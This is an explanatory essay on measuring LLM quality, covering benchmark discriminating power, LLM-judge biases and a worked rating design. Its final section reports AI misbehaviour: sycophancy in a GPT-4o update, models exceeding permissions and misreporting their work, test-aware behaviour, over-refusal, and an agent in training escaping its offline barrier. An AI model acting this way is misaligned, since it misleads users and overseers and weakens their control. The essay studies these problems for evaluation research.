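Discriminating power is how well a method separates models that really differ, for a given number of judgements. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) measures it as the share of model pairs whose 95% intervals don't overlap. This is stricter than an ordinary significance test, which requires the gap between two scores to be 1.96 times its standard error. Two equally wide intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds about 2.8 times its standard error, so a gap of a given size needs about twice as many votes to pass.

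A program that always picked the longer answer would separate almost any two models whose answers differ in average length, but it would only rank them by length. Li and colleagues therefore also compare each method's ranking with that of Arena's human voters. A pair of models scores 0 if either the method or the voters can't separate it. Otherwise it scores +1 if they rank the two models in the same order and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

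The table shows their results for 20 leading models from April 2024. Arena-Hard is their own set of prompts. An LLM judge rated the answers in every row except the last.

| Method | Prompts per model | Pairs separated | Agreement with Arena | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 500 | 87.4% | 90.9% | $20 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 800 | 83.2% | 82.5% | $10 |
| MT-Bench | 160 | 22.6% | 26.6% | $10 |
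| Arena's human votes | over 10,000 | 85.8% | | very high |

Some agreement scores are higher than the share of pairs separated, which the definition doesn't allow. They probably cover only the pairs that Arena separates. The methods also used different numbers of prompts, so the table doesn't show how informative one judgement is.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used their method to select 250 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and drew another 250 at random. The selected prompts separated 86.7% of model pairs, and the random ones separated 75.6%. The two sets differed much more in how well their rankings matched Arena's, with a rank correlation of 0.92 for the selected prompts and 0.46 for the random ones. The random prompts must therefore have ranked many pairs in the opposite order from human voters.

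Even perfect agreement with Arena would not prove that an order is right, because voters can miss errors.

### Fixed prompts

MT-Bench uses the same questions for every model, while Arena's visitors ask whatever they like. Lee compared human votes from both on the same pairs of models. The median variance in results between prompts was about 1.5 times as high on Arena (0.102) as on MT-Bench (0.066). Lee concludes that fixed prompts make each vote more informative.

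The ratio probably overstates the benefit. Almost every Arena prompt has only one vote per pair of models, so the Arena variance of 0.102 includes disagreement between voters. MT-Bench has several votes per question, and Lee lists the variation within questions separately, as 0.015. Adding that 0.015 to the MT-Bench variance would lower the ratio to roughly 1.3. A variance of 0.102 in single votes means that one model won nearly nine votes in ten, so the typical pair in this comparison was not close.

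MT-Bench shows no clear advantage over Arena for close pairs. Three of its 15 pairs had a margin of at most 0.10, and the median margin among those three, 0.037, takes 1,878 decisive votes to detect. Arena's six close pairs needed about 506. These groups are too small to show that MT-Bench is worse.

A fixed set also covers only the tasks its designers thought of. Lee warns that margins from such a set may not carry over to open-ended use, so a researcher who uses them to plan an open-ended study may collect too few votes.

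### Prompts on which two models differ

A researcher can also select prompts to suit the models being compared. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) had two models answer every prompt, measured how different the answers were and gave raters the most different pairs first. In one example, the models had to write a sentence containing the words kitchen, sit and table. One answer has a man sitting at a table in a kitchen and the other has the kitchen sitting at the table, so raters can easily choose between them.

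Ties were up to 54% less common on the 20% of prompts whose answers differed most than on a random sample of prompts. If 35% of comparisons normally end in a tie, a 54% drop would reduce the number of comparisons needed for a given number of decisive votes by about 23%. The reduction could be larger if the selection also removes prompts on which raters would pick a winner at random.

The method may work less well for current models. Boubdir and colleagues tested models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, which made obvious mistakes. Their measure of difference compares the probabilities each model assigned to its own words, so it can pick out answers that differ in confidence or phrasing but not in quality. The selected prompts also don't represent what people usually ask, so a model that wins 60% of votes on them could have a much smaller lead in everyday use.

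### Harder and expert prompts

Arena-Hard selects difficult prompts. Li and colleagues started with 200,000 prompts from Arena and had GPT-4 Turbo check each for seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. They kept prompts with at least six of the seven and sampled 500 across 250 topics. Scoring all the prompts cost about $500.

In three pairs of models, the stronger model's win rate rose with the number of these qualities in the prompt. But one model in each pair was clearly stronger, as with GPT-4 and Llama 2. On Arena's text board in November 2026, the leader's margin over second place was no wider on hard prompts than overall. Prompts that were too hard for Llama 2 may now be easy for every leading model, so a set of hard prompts needs regular replacement.

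The selection leaves out much ordinary use. Li and colleagues removed all non-English prompts and all conversations with more than one turn. They also dropped topics with low average scores, such as requests for flirting advice.

Questions written by experts can stay difficult for longer but are expensive. Li and colleagues report that GPQA, a set of about 500 multiple-choice science questions, cost over $120,000 to produce. Open-ended answers also need experts to grade them. *EuroExec*, which used specialists to grade business decisions, warns that a different panel would produce different numbers and that adding new models becomes impractical once the original experts are unavailable. Having each new panel also grade one older model would at least show how much stricter or more lenient the new panel is than the original.

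### Longer conversations and answers that run

A longer conversation gives a model more chances to make a visible mistake, but it also takes more of a rater's time. A typical HUMAINE session lasted 15 minutes, enough time for about 15 one-minute votes. The number of votes needed to separate two models is inversely proportional to the square of the margin between them, so the longer session makes better use of a rater's time only if it makes the margin at least 3.9 times as large, for example 0.08 instead of 0.02. No study has measured the same models both ways. HUMAINE's scores were still close together, so length alone does not guarantee large margins.

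Letting raters run the answers doesn't guarantee large margins either. Lee found many apparently close pairs in BigCodeArena votes from conversations with at least two exchanges. Running a program shows whether it works, but people also care whether its code is readable and easy to maintain. Arena's front-end coding board, by contrast, separates models clearly.

These methods suit software and long projects, but they reveal little about which model better answers a quick question about a recipe or a rash.

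### Separate ratings for each quality

Asking about each quality separately can reveal differences that cancel out in an overall vote.

Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, show how to study one quality at a time. They assembled about 3,000 pairs of Python programs that solve the same problem but differ in comments, division into modules, computational complexity or readability. Three experts from a group of 73 rated each pair on a six-point scale with no neutral option. Since both programs work, the ratings reflect taste rather than correctness. The ratings measure how much experts value a quality, but to compare models, a researcher would also have to measure how often each model's code has it.

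Asking more questions increases the risk of a false positive. If a study asks five independent questions and tests each at the 5% level, equal models have a 23% chance of showing at least one significant difference. Testing each question at the 1% level lowers that chance to about 5% but requires about 41% more decisive votes per question. Raters may also declare many ties, as HUMAINE's participants did on trust, and a fixed list of questions can miss a quality that matters to users.

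### What an LLM judge's vote is worth

An LLM judge makes comparisons cheap. Li and colleagues obtained 1,000 judgements of one model for $20. Their judge first wrote its own solution to each prompt, then compared the model's answer with one from a fixed opponent, an early GPT-4, seeing the two answers in both orders. Using a single opponent avoids comparing every pair of models, which would mean 190 pairs for 20 models. A judge can instead grade each answer alone, but *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* warns that this may miss subtle differences and that the grades may shift when the judge model changes.

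The value of a cheap judgement depends on how often the judge agrees with people. If the judge matches a share *a* of people's choices and errs at random on the rest, it multiplies the preference margin by 2*a* − 1. The table applies this formula to a model that people prefer 56% of the time, using Arena-Hard's price.

| Judge matches people's choices | Margin left | Judgements needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
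| 90% | 0.048 | about 1,140 | $23 |
| 70% | 0.024 | about 4,570 | $91 |
| 54% | 0.005 | about 114,000 | $2,280 |

Even the last row is affordable for a company. The greater danger is systematic error, which more judgements cannot correct.

Agreement can be as high as in the first row. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini's choices with those of native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese. When neither the model nor the speaker called a tie, they chose the same answer 88% to 93% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement was lower, at 0.63 to 0.66, mainly because they disagreed about which pairs were ties. The study had one annotator and about 100 pairs per language. It also compared ordinary models with versions whose safety training the researchers had disabled, so in some pairs one model refused and the other helped. Answers from two rival chatbots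 would often be harder to tell apart.

Agreement is much lower on creative writing. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tested judges on 1,800 pairs of English and Chinese texts with similar length and no obvious errors. In each pair, at least two of three trained annotators had preferred the same text. Fourteen general-purpose models matched the annotators' choices 53.9% of the time on average, ranging from 42.0% to 68.7% depending on the model and language.

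Some of the judges were not guessing, although the paper treats their average score as no better than chance. OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0% on 600 Chinese pairs, about four standard errors below 50%, so it must have consistently favoured some kinds of writing that the annotators disliked. A reward model that writes out its reasoning before deciding reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. Two similar models scored only 50% to 63%, so written reasoning alone doesn't explain that result. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

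### Order, padding and repetition

An LLM judge's choice can depend on which answer it reads first. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Swapping the answers changed 32% of the verdicts of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, and 14.7% of those of MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger one. Adding harmless padding changed about 55% of the small model's verdicts and 13% of the stronger models'. Showing each pair in both orders removes most of the effect of position on the ranking, but requires twice as many judgments.

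Consistent answers can also hide position bias. Mokhova and colleagues asked models whether they preferred, for example, more or fewer code comments, then had them choose between two programs. Qwen3-8B chose the program that matched its stated preference 90% of the time. But when the researchers swapped the order of the options, it never chose the same program as before, so it had been choosing by position.

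The same judge may also give different verdicts on the same pair. In one test in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), the judge's chance of choosing a particular answer was between 20% and 80% for 43% of pairs. Another test used 120 comparisons to find the best items in a list. Correcting for the judge's bias raised the share of these items found from 50% to 61%, and also concentrating comparisons on items near the cutoff raised it to 82%.

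Combining several verdicts helps little if the judges make the same mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, using the majority of five votes instead of a single vote raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Shared errors may not explain the small gain, because majority voting can't be expected to help a judge that is wrong more than half the time.

Judges can still rank models well when answers are either right or wrong. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, had a small open model from OpenAI compare answers to questions from five benchmarks without seeing the answer key. On four of them, its ranking put only 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order by true accuracy. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge on which the judge scored 4.9%, the figure was 20%, and it rose to 38% when the judge marked each answer right or wrong instead of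 comparing answers.

In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to choose on something other than correctness. One cue was whether an answer repeated text after reaching its conclusion. Remeli and Hardt tested this with o3 as the judge, adding three copies of the question and answer to one of the two answers. When both answers were right or both wrong, adding the copies to the first answer lowered o3's rate of choosing it from 65% to 29%, while adding them to the second raised that rate to 81%. When only one answer was right, repetition had no clear effect.

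Less accurate models repeated themselves more often, which helped the judge rank them correctly. Repetition would not help it rank two leading models that both stop where they should. The researchers also excluded models within one percentage point of another in accuracy, and report that this had little effect on the overall correlation. But when models vary widely in ability, most pairs are easy to order, so a high overall correlation doesn't show that a judge can separate models of similar ability.

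### Correcting a judge with human labels

A researcher can estimate a judge's error rates by having people check some of its verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows why these estimates matter. Suppose model A is right 70% of the time and model B 80%, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. A's measured accuracy is 72% (0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.30) and B's is 78%. The measured gap is six points instead of ten, but the researcher can recover the true gap if the judge's error rates are known and the same for both models.

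If A writes more convincingly and the judge accepts half of its wrong answers, A's measured accuracy rises to 78%, the same as B's. Applying the same correction to both models can't fix this. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that in one case, a judge underestimated two models' accuracy on engineering questions by similar amounts, so the measured gap was correct only by chance. Another judge greatly exaggerated the gap. The most reliable method the paper compared used human labels to correct the judge separately for each model.

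Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge model no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of human labels needed for an estimate of the same precision.

Suppose, for example, that a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. In the best case, the judge catches all of the model's errors, and its only mistakes are rejecting correct answers. The model's errors and the judge's mistakes each make up 10% of all answers, so half of the answers the judge rejects are correct. Its verdicts then explain only 44% of the variation in whether answers are right, so the researcher needs about 560 human labels instead of 1,000. As the model and the judge both approach perfect accuracy, the number needed falls toward 500 but never below it.

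A judge much more accurate than the model being evaluated could save more human labels, but there may be no such judge for the strongest models. Dorner and colleagues also found that savings in practice were smaller than the theoretical limit. The result assumes that researchers check the judge against human labels. Researchers who skip this check don't need any human labels, but they can't tell how wrong the judge is.

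### A worked design for two close models

Suppose a company uses model A and wants to know whether its customers would prefer model B. It first decides on the smallest preference that would justify switching, say 53%, a margin of 0.03 over an even split. It then draws prompts at random from recent customer requests, because ratings on a set of difficult puzzles wouldn't measure which model customers prefer for their own requests.

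In a pilot of 100 comparisons, raters call 10 ties and B wins 49 of the other 90. B's win rate excluding ties is 54%, with a 95% interval from 44% to 65%, which is too wide to use for planning. The company should plan for its chosen margin of 0.03 and use the pilot to estimate how often raters call ties and how long each comparison takes, say three minutes.

Detecting a margin of 0.03 takes about 2,900 decisive votes, and showing that two equally preferred models lie between 47% and 53% takes about 3,000. The company can plan for 3,000 votes to cover both. If 10% of comparisons are ties, collecting those votes takes about 3,330 comparisons and 167 hours of rating.

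If this is too expensive, an LLM judge can set aside requests on which the two answers make the same points. Suppose these are 40% of requests, and voters would choose between such answers at random. The margin on the remaining 60% is then 0.05, which takes about 1,050 votes to detect. The judge should assess only whether the answers differ, since selecting requests by which answer is better would bias the result toward the judge's own ratings. The company should collect a few hundred votes on the excluded requests to check that they split about evenly. Its main result would then apply only to requests on which the answers differ.

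In either version, raters should see finished answers without model names, in random order. Most requests need only one vote, but several votes on each of 100 sampled requests would help show whether raters are indifferent or have opposite tastes. A specialist should check both answers to those 100 requests for errors. The company should fix the number of votes in advance. If it tested the result five times, at equal intervals, and stopped at the first significant difference, the chance of a false positive would rise from 5% to about 14%.

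The table shows what the company could report for three possible results.

| B's share of decisive votes | 95% interval | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| 53% of 3,000 | 51.2% to 54.8% | Raters prefer B, but the preference may be smaller than the company wanted |
| 51% of 3,000 | 49.2% to 52.8% | No preference detected, and any preference is probably too small to justify switching |
| 51% of 500 | 46.6% to 55.4% | Too few votes to tell whether there is a preference that matters |

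The second result also passes the equivalence test, because its 90% interval, from 49.5% to 52.5%, lies within the limits of 47% and 53%. The company can say that raters like the two models about equally on its customers' requests. It should report the specialist's findings separately. If A's answers contained 15 serious errors and B's contained 5, the company would have a good reason to choose B despite the nearly even votes.

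## What ratings can and cannot show about progress in alignment

Specialists can count errors that voters miss, but developers also want to know whether a model is honest, stays within its instructions and avoids doing harm. Alignment is how well an AI system pursues its operators' intended goals without misreading them or causing unintended damage. Researchers have often used preference scores to measure alignment, but a model can gain votes while its alignment stays the same or gets worse.

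### From a preference score to an alignment score

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proposed that an aligned assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. A year later, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare answers for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and converted the choices into an Elo score, the kind used in chess, for each quality. If both scores rose, it was natural to conclude that the model had become better aligned.

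That conclusion was reasonable at the time, because crowdworkers in the harmlessness conversations deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers and then judged the answers for harm. Early models also failed in ways anyone could see. An Arena vote is much weaker evidence about alignment, because visitors ask whatever they like and pick an answer for any reason.

A rising score of this kind shows progress in alignment only if four things are true:

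1. Raters perceive the behaviour that matters.
2. When they perceive it, they vote for the aligned version.
3. The prompts give models an occasion to show it.
4. Scores from different dates measure the same thing.

### Whether raters see the behaviour and reward it

Raters often can't detect the behaviour relevant to alignment. HUMAINE's participants called a tie in 65% of judgements about trust, ethics and safety, and Wen's raters approved about two thirds of a trained model's wrong answers.

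The problem is worse when models carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Suppose a user asks an assistant to free up space on a shared drive. One model deletes a colleague's drafts without asking and reports that it has removed some unneeded files. Another stops to ask whether the drafts are still in use. A rater who reads only the final messages may well prefer the first model, because it finished the job. If a model conceals things, fewer raters will notice as it gets better at concealing them.

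Raters may also see the behaviour clearly and vote against it. On Arena, the person who wrote the prompt is also the voter. Suppose 2% of prompts ask for something harmful, one model refuses all of these while its rival complies, and voters always choose the model that complies. If the models are otherwise equal, the one that refuses wins 49% of votes and scores 7 points lower, which was the gap between first and second place on Arena's text board in November 2026. Bai's crowdworkers avoided this problem because they judged harm separately and had no personal use for the answers.

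Flattery is a milder case, since Prolific found that a more sycophantic answer is slightly more likely to win. Raters also like models that follow instructions and solve their problems, which developers want too, so these findings don't mean that raters usually reward bad behaviour. But a single vote combines all these reasons, so we can't tell from a higher score which of them produced it.

### Behaviour that ordinary prompts rarely bring out

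Some of the most serious faults appear only in unusual situations, such as a task that a model can't finish without breaking a rule. Suppose model A breaks the rule in one conversation in 1,000 and model B never does. Even if every rater notices and votes accordingly, B wins only 50.05% of votes. Detecting that lead would take about 10.5 million decisive votes, more than the 9.2 million votes of all kinds on Arena's text board.

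A test that deliberately creates the situation needs far fewer trials. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in its products, while GPT-6 Astra never did. About 15 runs of each model would be enough to detect a difference that large with 90% power.

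These figures come from OpenAI's test of its own product, but they still show how much results depend on the choice of prompts. Two models could be almost tied in ordinary use but behave very differently in the situation that worries the developer most.

### What a relative score hides

Bradley–Terry scores are relative, so they don't change if every model on a list becomes more honest or more deceptive in a way that affects each model's votes equally.

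Old models stay on leaderboards and can serve as a fixed reference for newer ones. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, kept nearly the same Arena score from March to November 2026 while newer models overtook it. When all the new models share a change, comparing them with old models shows only whether voters like the change.

Suppose two companies' old models both score 1,400, and each company releases a successor that changes in the same way. The table shows changes in substance and flattery by how many points they add or subtract through voters' choices.

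| Change in both new models | New against new | New against old | New models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance better by 20 points | 50% | 52.9% | 1,420 |
| Flattery greater by 20 points | 50% | 52.9% | 1,420 |
| Substance worse by 10 points, flattery greater by 30 | 50% | 52.9% | 1,420 |
| More rule-breaking, which no voter notices | 50% | 50% | 1,400 |

In the third row, both companies have made their models worse in substance but can still announce a gain of 20 points. That gain has a 90% chance of being statistically significant after about 3,200 decisive votes against an old model. The size of the flattery effect is realistic, since one standard deviation of extra sycophancy is worth about 20 points by Prolific's within-model estimate.

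A site could add a term for flattery to the fit, as Prolific did when it recalculated its ranking. That would separate the first row from the second, but it works only for faults that someone has thought to measure. In the fourth row, the votes contain nothing for such a term to detect.

The old models are also a fixed reference only if voters' tastes stay the same. If voters grow tired of flattery, an old flattering model will lose points to its rivals even though its answers are the same. Once a developer withdraws an old model, it receives no new votes, so the site must compare it with new models through a chain of opponents, using votes that different people cast at different times.

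### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings can reward a fault, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days of release because it flattered people and went along with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

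The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and that a model's memory of a user sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence that memory does so in general.

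Before a release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of prompts, had experts chat with it, and gave it to a small share of users in an A/B test. The A/B test tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, choices between two answers side by side, and how much people used the model. For the April update, results on the fixed prompts generally looked good, and the A/B tests suggested that users liked the model.

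Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its change in tone and style. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. The company's published principles discouraged sycophancy, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. Its safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.

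OpenAI then had to choose between favourable numbers and the testers' impressions. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that users had complained about the model's manner.

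OpenAI says in a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback. A flattering answer can be pleasant even though a week of such answers makes an assistant useless for advice. The A/B tests may therefore have correctly measured what people liked in the moment.

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback in both the training reward and the check before release. A model that became sycophantic by learning to earn more approval would therefore also do better on that check. An independent measure could have revealed the problem, but the closest thing OpenAI had was the testers' unease.

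After the rollback, OpenAI said that it would:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good;
- add tests for sycophancy to its review;
- give more weight to experts' hands-on testing;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before release;
- announce small updates and explain their known limitations.

The episode is strong evidence that approval can rise as a fault gets worse, but weaker evidence about blind votes between rival models. OpenAI published no win rates for the update, so the side-by-side choices may have been less favourable than the thumbs-up rates. It also didn't report what share of users disliked the new manner. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, a small minority could have produced many complaints.

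### GPT-6.1 Astra and what followed

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from its own behaviour tests. It had planned to release the model in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the tests showed more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without asking first.

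Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less prone to "model laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. Users would probably have welcomed this improvement. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. A person comparing finished work might have preferred the more persistent model, particularly if its report left out the steps it had taken without permission.

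OpenAI has since released other models. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on GPT-6.1 Terra, appeared on 26 October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company announced GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and described it as its most capable model for complex professional work. A version of GPT-6.2 for everyday chat reached paying ChatGPT users about a week later, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*.

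The new release did not fully solve the problem of honest reporting. According to the summary of OpenAI's safety report in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception", whose title fits this behavior.

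OpenAI was therefore willing to release a model that did worse than its predecessor on one measure of honest reporting. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been worse still, or may have failed on more measures at once. Outsiders can't tell how much the behaviour improved from the shelved model to the released one, because no comparable figures have been published for the two. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra does show that a developer can find, without user votes, an alignment problem serious enough to stop a release.

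### How closely preference follows capability

Even when voters are right that a new model is better, alignment work may not be the reason. A larger model with more training usually gives better answers, which people prefer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely preference scores and safety test results follow general capability. The term means presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

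They began with 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put all the benchmarks on one scale and used the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most as each model's capability score. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety measure and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed.

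| Measure (higher means safer or preferred) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS, recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench, with a language model as judge | 0.79 |
| Arena | 0.62 |
| MACHIAVELLI, ethical conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so Arena's ranking matched capability almost as closely as another capability benchmark would. The ranking also correlated at 0.62 with the computation used in training. Ren and colleagues conclude that a developer can raise such scores without making its models safer than ordinary progress would have made them.

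A correlation of 0.62 still leaves about 61% of the variation in Arena's order unexplained. Better alignment could account for some of that, but so could style and chance. The estimate is also imprecise. If all 26 models had Arena scores, the 95% interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.8.

The models dated from 2024 or earlier and ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the strongest open models of the time. Over such a wide range, preference and capability will usually agree. Among the leading models of 2026 they can disagree. For example, Claude Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.6 on Epoch AI's index but lost to it in chat votes. We can therefore infer little from the exact figure of 0.62 about neighbouring models at the top of a current leaderboard.

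More capable models in the study tended to win more votes and to be more sycophantic. These two correlations don't establish that sycophancy won them the votes. Even if both were calculated from the same models, the correlation between votes and sycophancy could be anywhere from about −0.17 to nearly 1. Measuring it directly would show how closely the two are related.

If helpfulness is part of alignment, as Askell's team proposed, a more capable model that helps people more is better aligned in that respect. But that improvement would probably have come from building a larger model anyway, so researchers need to compare models of equal capability before crediting a training method with improving alignment. Even then, a higher preference score is ambiguous, because raters could be responding to the model's honesty or to its charm.

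### Tests, audits and incident records

More direct evidence comes from tests in which the researcher knows what good behaviour would be. To test for sycophancy, a researcher can ask a model the same factual question twice, each time writing as a user who favours a different answer. A model that changes its answer to match is being sycophantic, and researchers can count these changes without collecting preference ratings.

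Honesty is harder to test because it is not the same as accuracy. A statement is honest if it matches what the model itself treats as true, even if that is wrong. A model that has learned more facts will do better on TruthfulQA's 817 questions about popular misconceptions without necessarily being more honest. This probably explains much of the high correlation between TruthfulQA scores and capability.

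The choice of formula can cause the same confusion. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is right on 90% of questions and always reports 90% confidence, while another is right on 60% and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. Their Brier scores, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, are 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better. Most of that difference reflects accuracy. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and performance on the Brier score, but only 0.20 when they measured calibration error separately.

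The main limit of targeted tests is that models may recognise them. Suppose a model breaks rules in 10% of real tasks but never when it suspects a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. Researchers will see it break rules in 1% of tests. A second model that behaves the same way but recognises only half the tests will appear to break rules five times as often, in 5% of tests.

Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra is remarkably aware of when someone is evaluating it, so its good results may partly reflect better behavior during evaluations than at other times. According to thezvi's summary, GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of this awareness.

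Different tests can also rank the same models in opposite orders. In OpenAI's test, GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised target far more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Mint reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. Both results can be correct because the situations differed. OpenAI had also based its test on an earlier incident, so the company's training may have improved behaviour in similar cases more than in others.

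A model that breaks no rules in 300 independent runs could still have a true violation rate as high as 1%. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Automated audits test a wider range of situations. One language model plays a user or an attacker and tries many approaches, and another program or model checks the results for bad behaviour. OpenAI used automated attackers to look for ways around GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, and its report on GPT-6.1 Terra includes mental-health tests with simulated hostile users.

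The weakness of audits is that the checker makes mistakes. Suppose an audit produces 10,000 conversations, ten of which contain a serious fault. A checker that catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 108 conversations, only 7% of them correctly. People can read 108 conversations much faster than 10,000, so the audit is still worthwhile. But they won't see the two faults the checker missed, and if it tends to miss one kind of deception, running more conversations will not help.

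Incident records cover events outside planned tests. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around the barrier meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. Preference votes could not have revealed this because no user was comparing answers.

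Incident records cover only incidents that someone noticed and reported, and they rarely include the number of tasks in which nothing went wrong. If one model causes two incidents in a million tasks and another causes six in ten million, the second has more incidents but a lower incident rate. A company that improves its monitoring may also report more incidents even as its models become safer.

### What ratings remain good for

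Preference ratings are still the most direct way to learn whether people find a model useful and like its manner. Users are the best judges of whether an explanation is clear to a beginner or a reply to a grieving person sounds cold, and a developer can't settle either question with an automatic test.

Ratings can also show when a safety measure makes a model less helpful. Geekweek reports that the chat version of GPT-6.2 refused legitimate requests slightly more often in tests with difficult prompts. A person who is refused an answer about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix will notice at once. If many such people vote against the new model, the developer learns that its safeguards have become too broad.

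People can report harms they feel, such as pressure, condescension or flattery that becomes tiresome, but their ratings may depend on when they are asked. OpenAI's users seemed to like the April 2025 update to GPT-4o in a short trial, but complaints followed within days of its release. After rolling the update back, OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight. A developer could ask the same people to rate a model after one answer, a week and a month, and whether they regretted following any of its advice. Even a month may be too short for someone to discover that a confident answer about taxes was wrong.

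A developer can combine the two kinds of evidence by first rejecting versions that fail its behaviour tests, then using preference votes to choose among the rest. Some good changes, such as less flattery, will probably lose a model votes.
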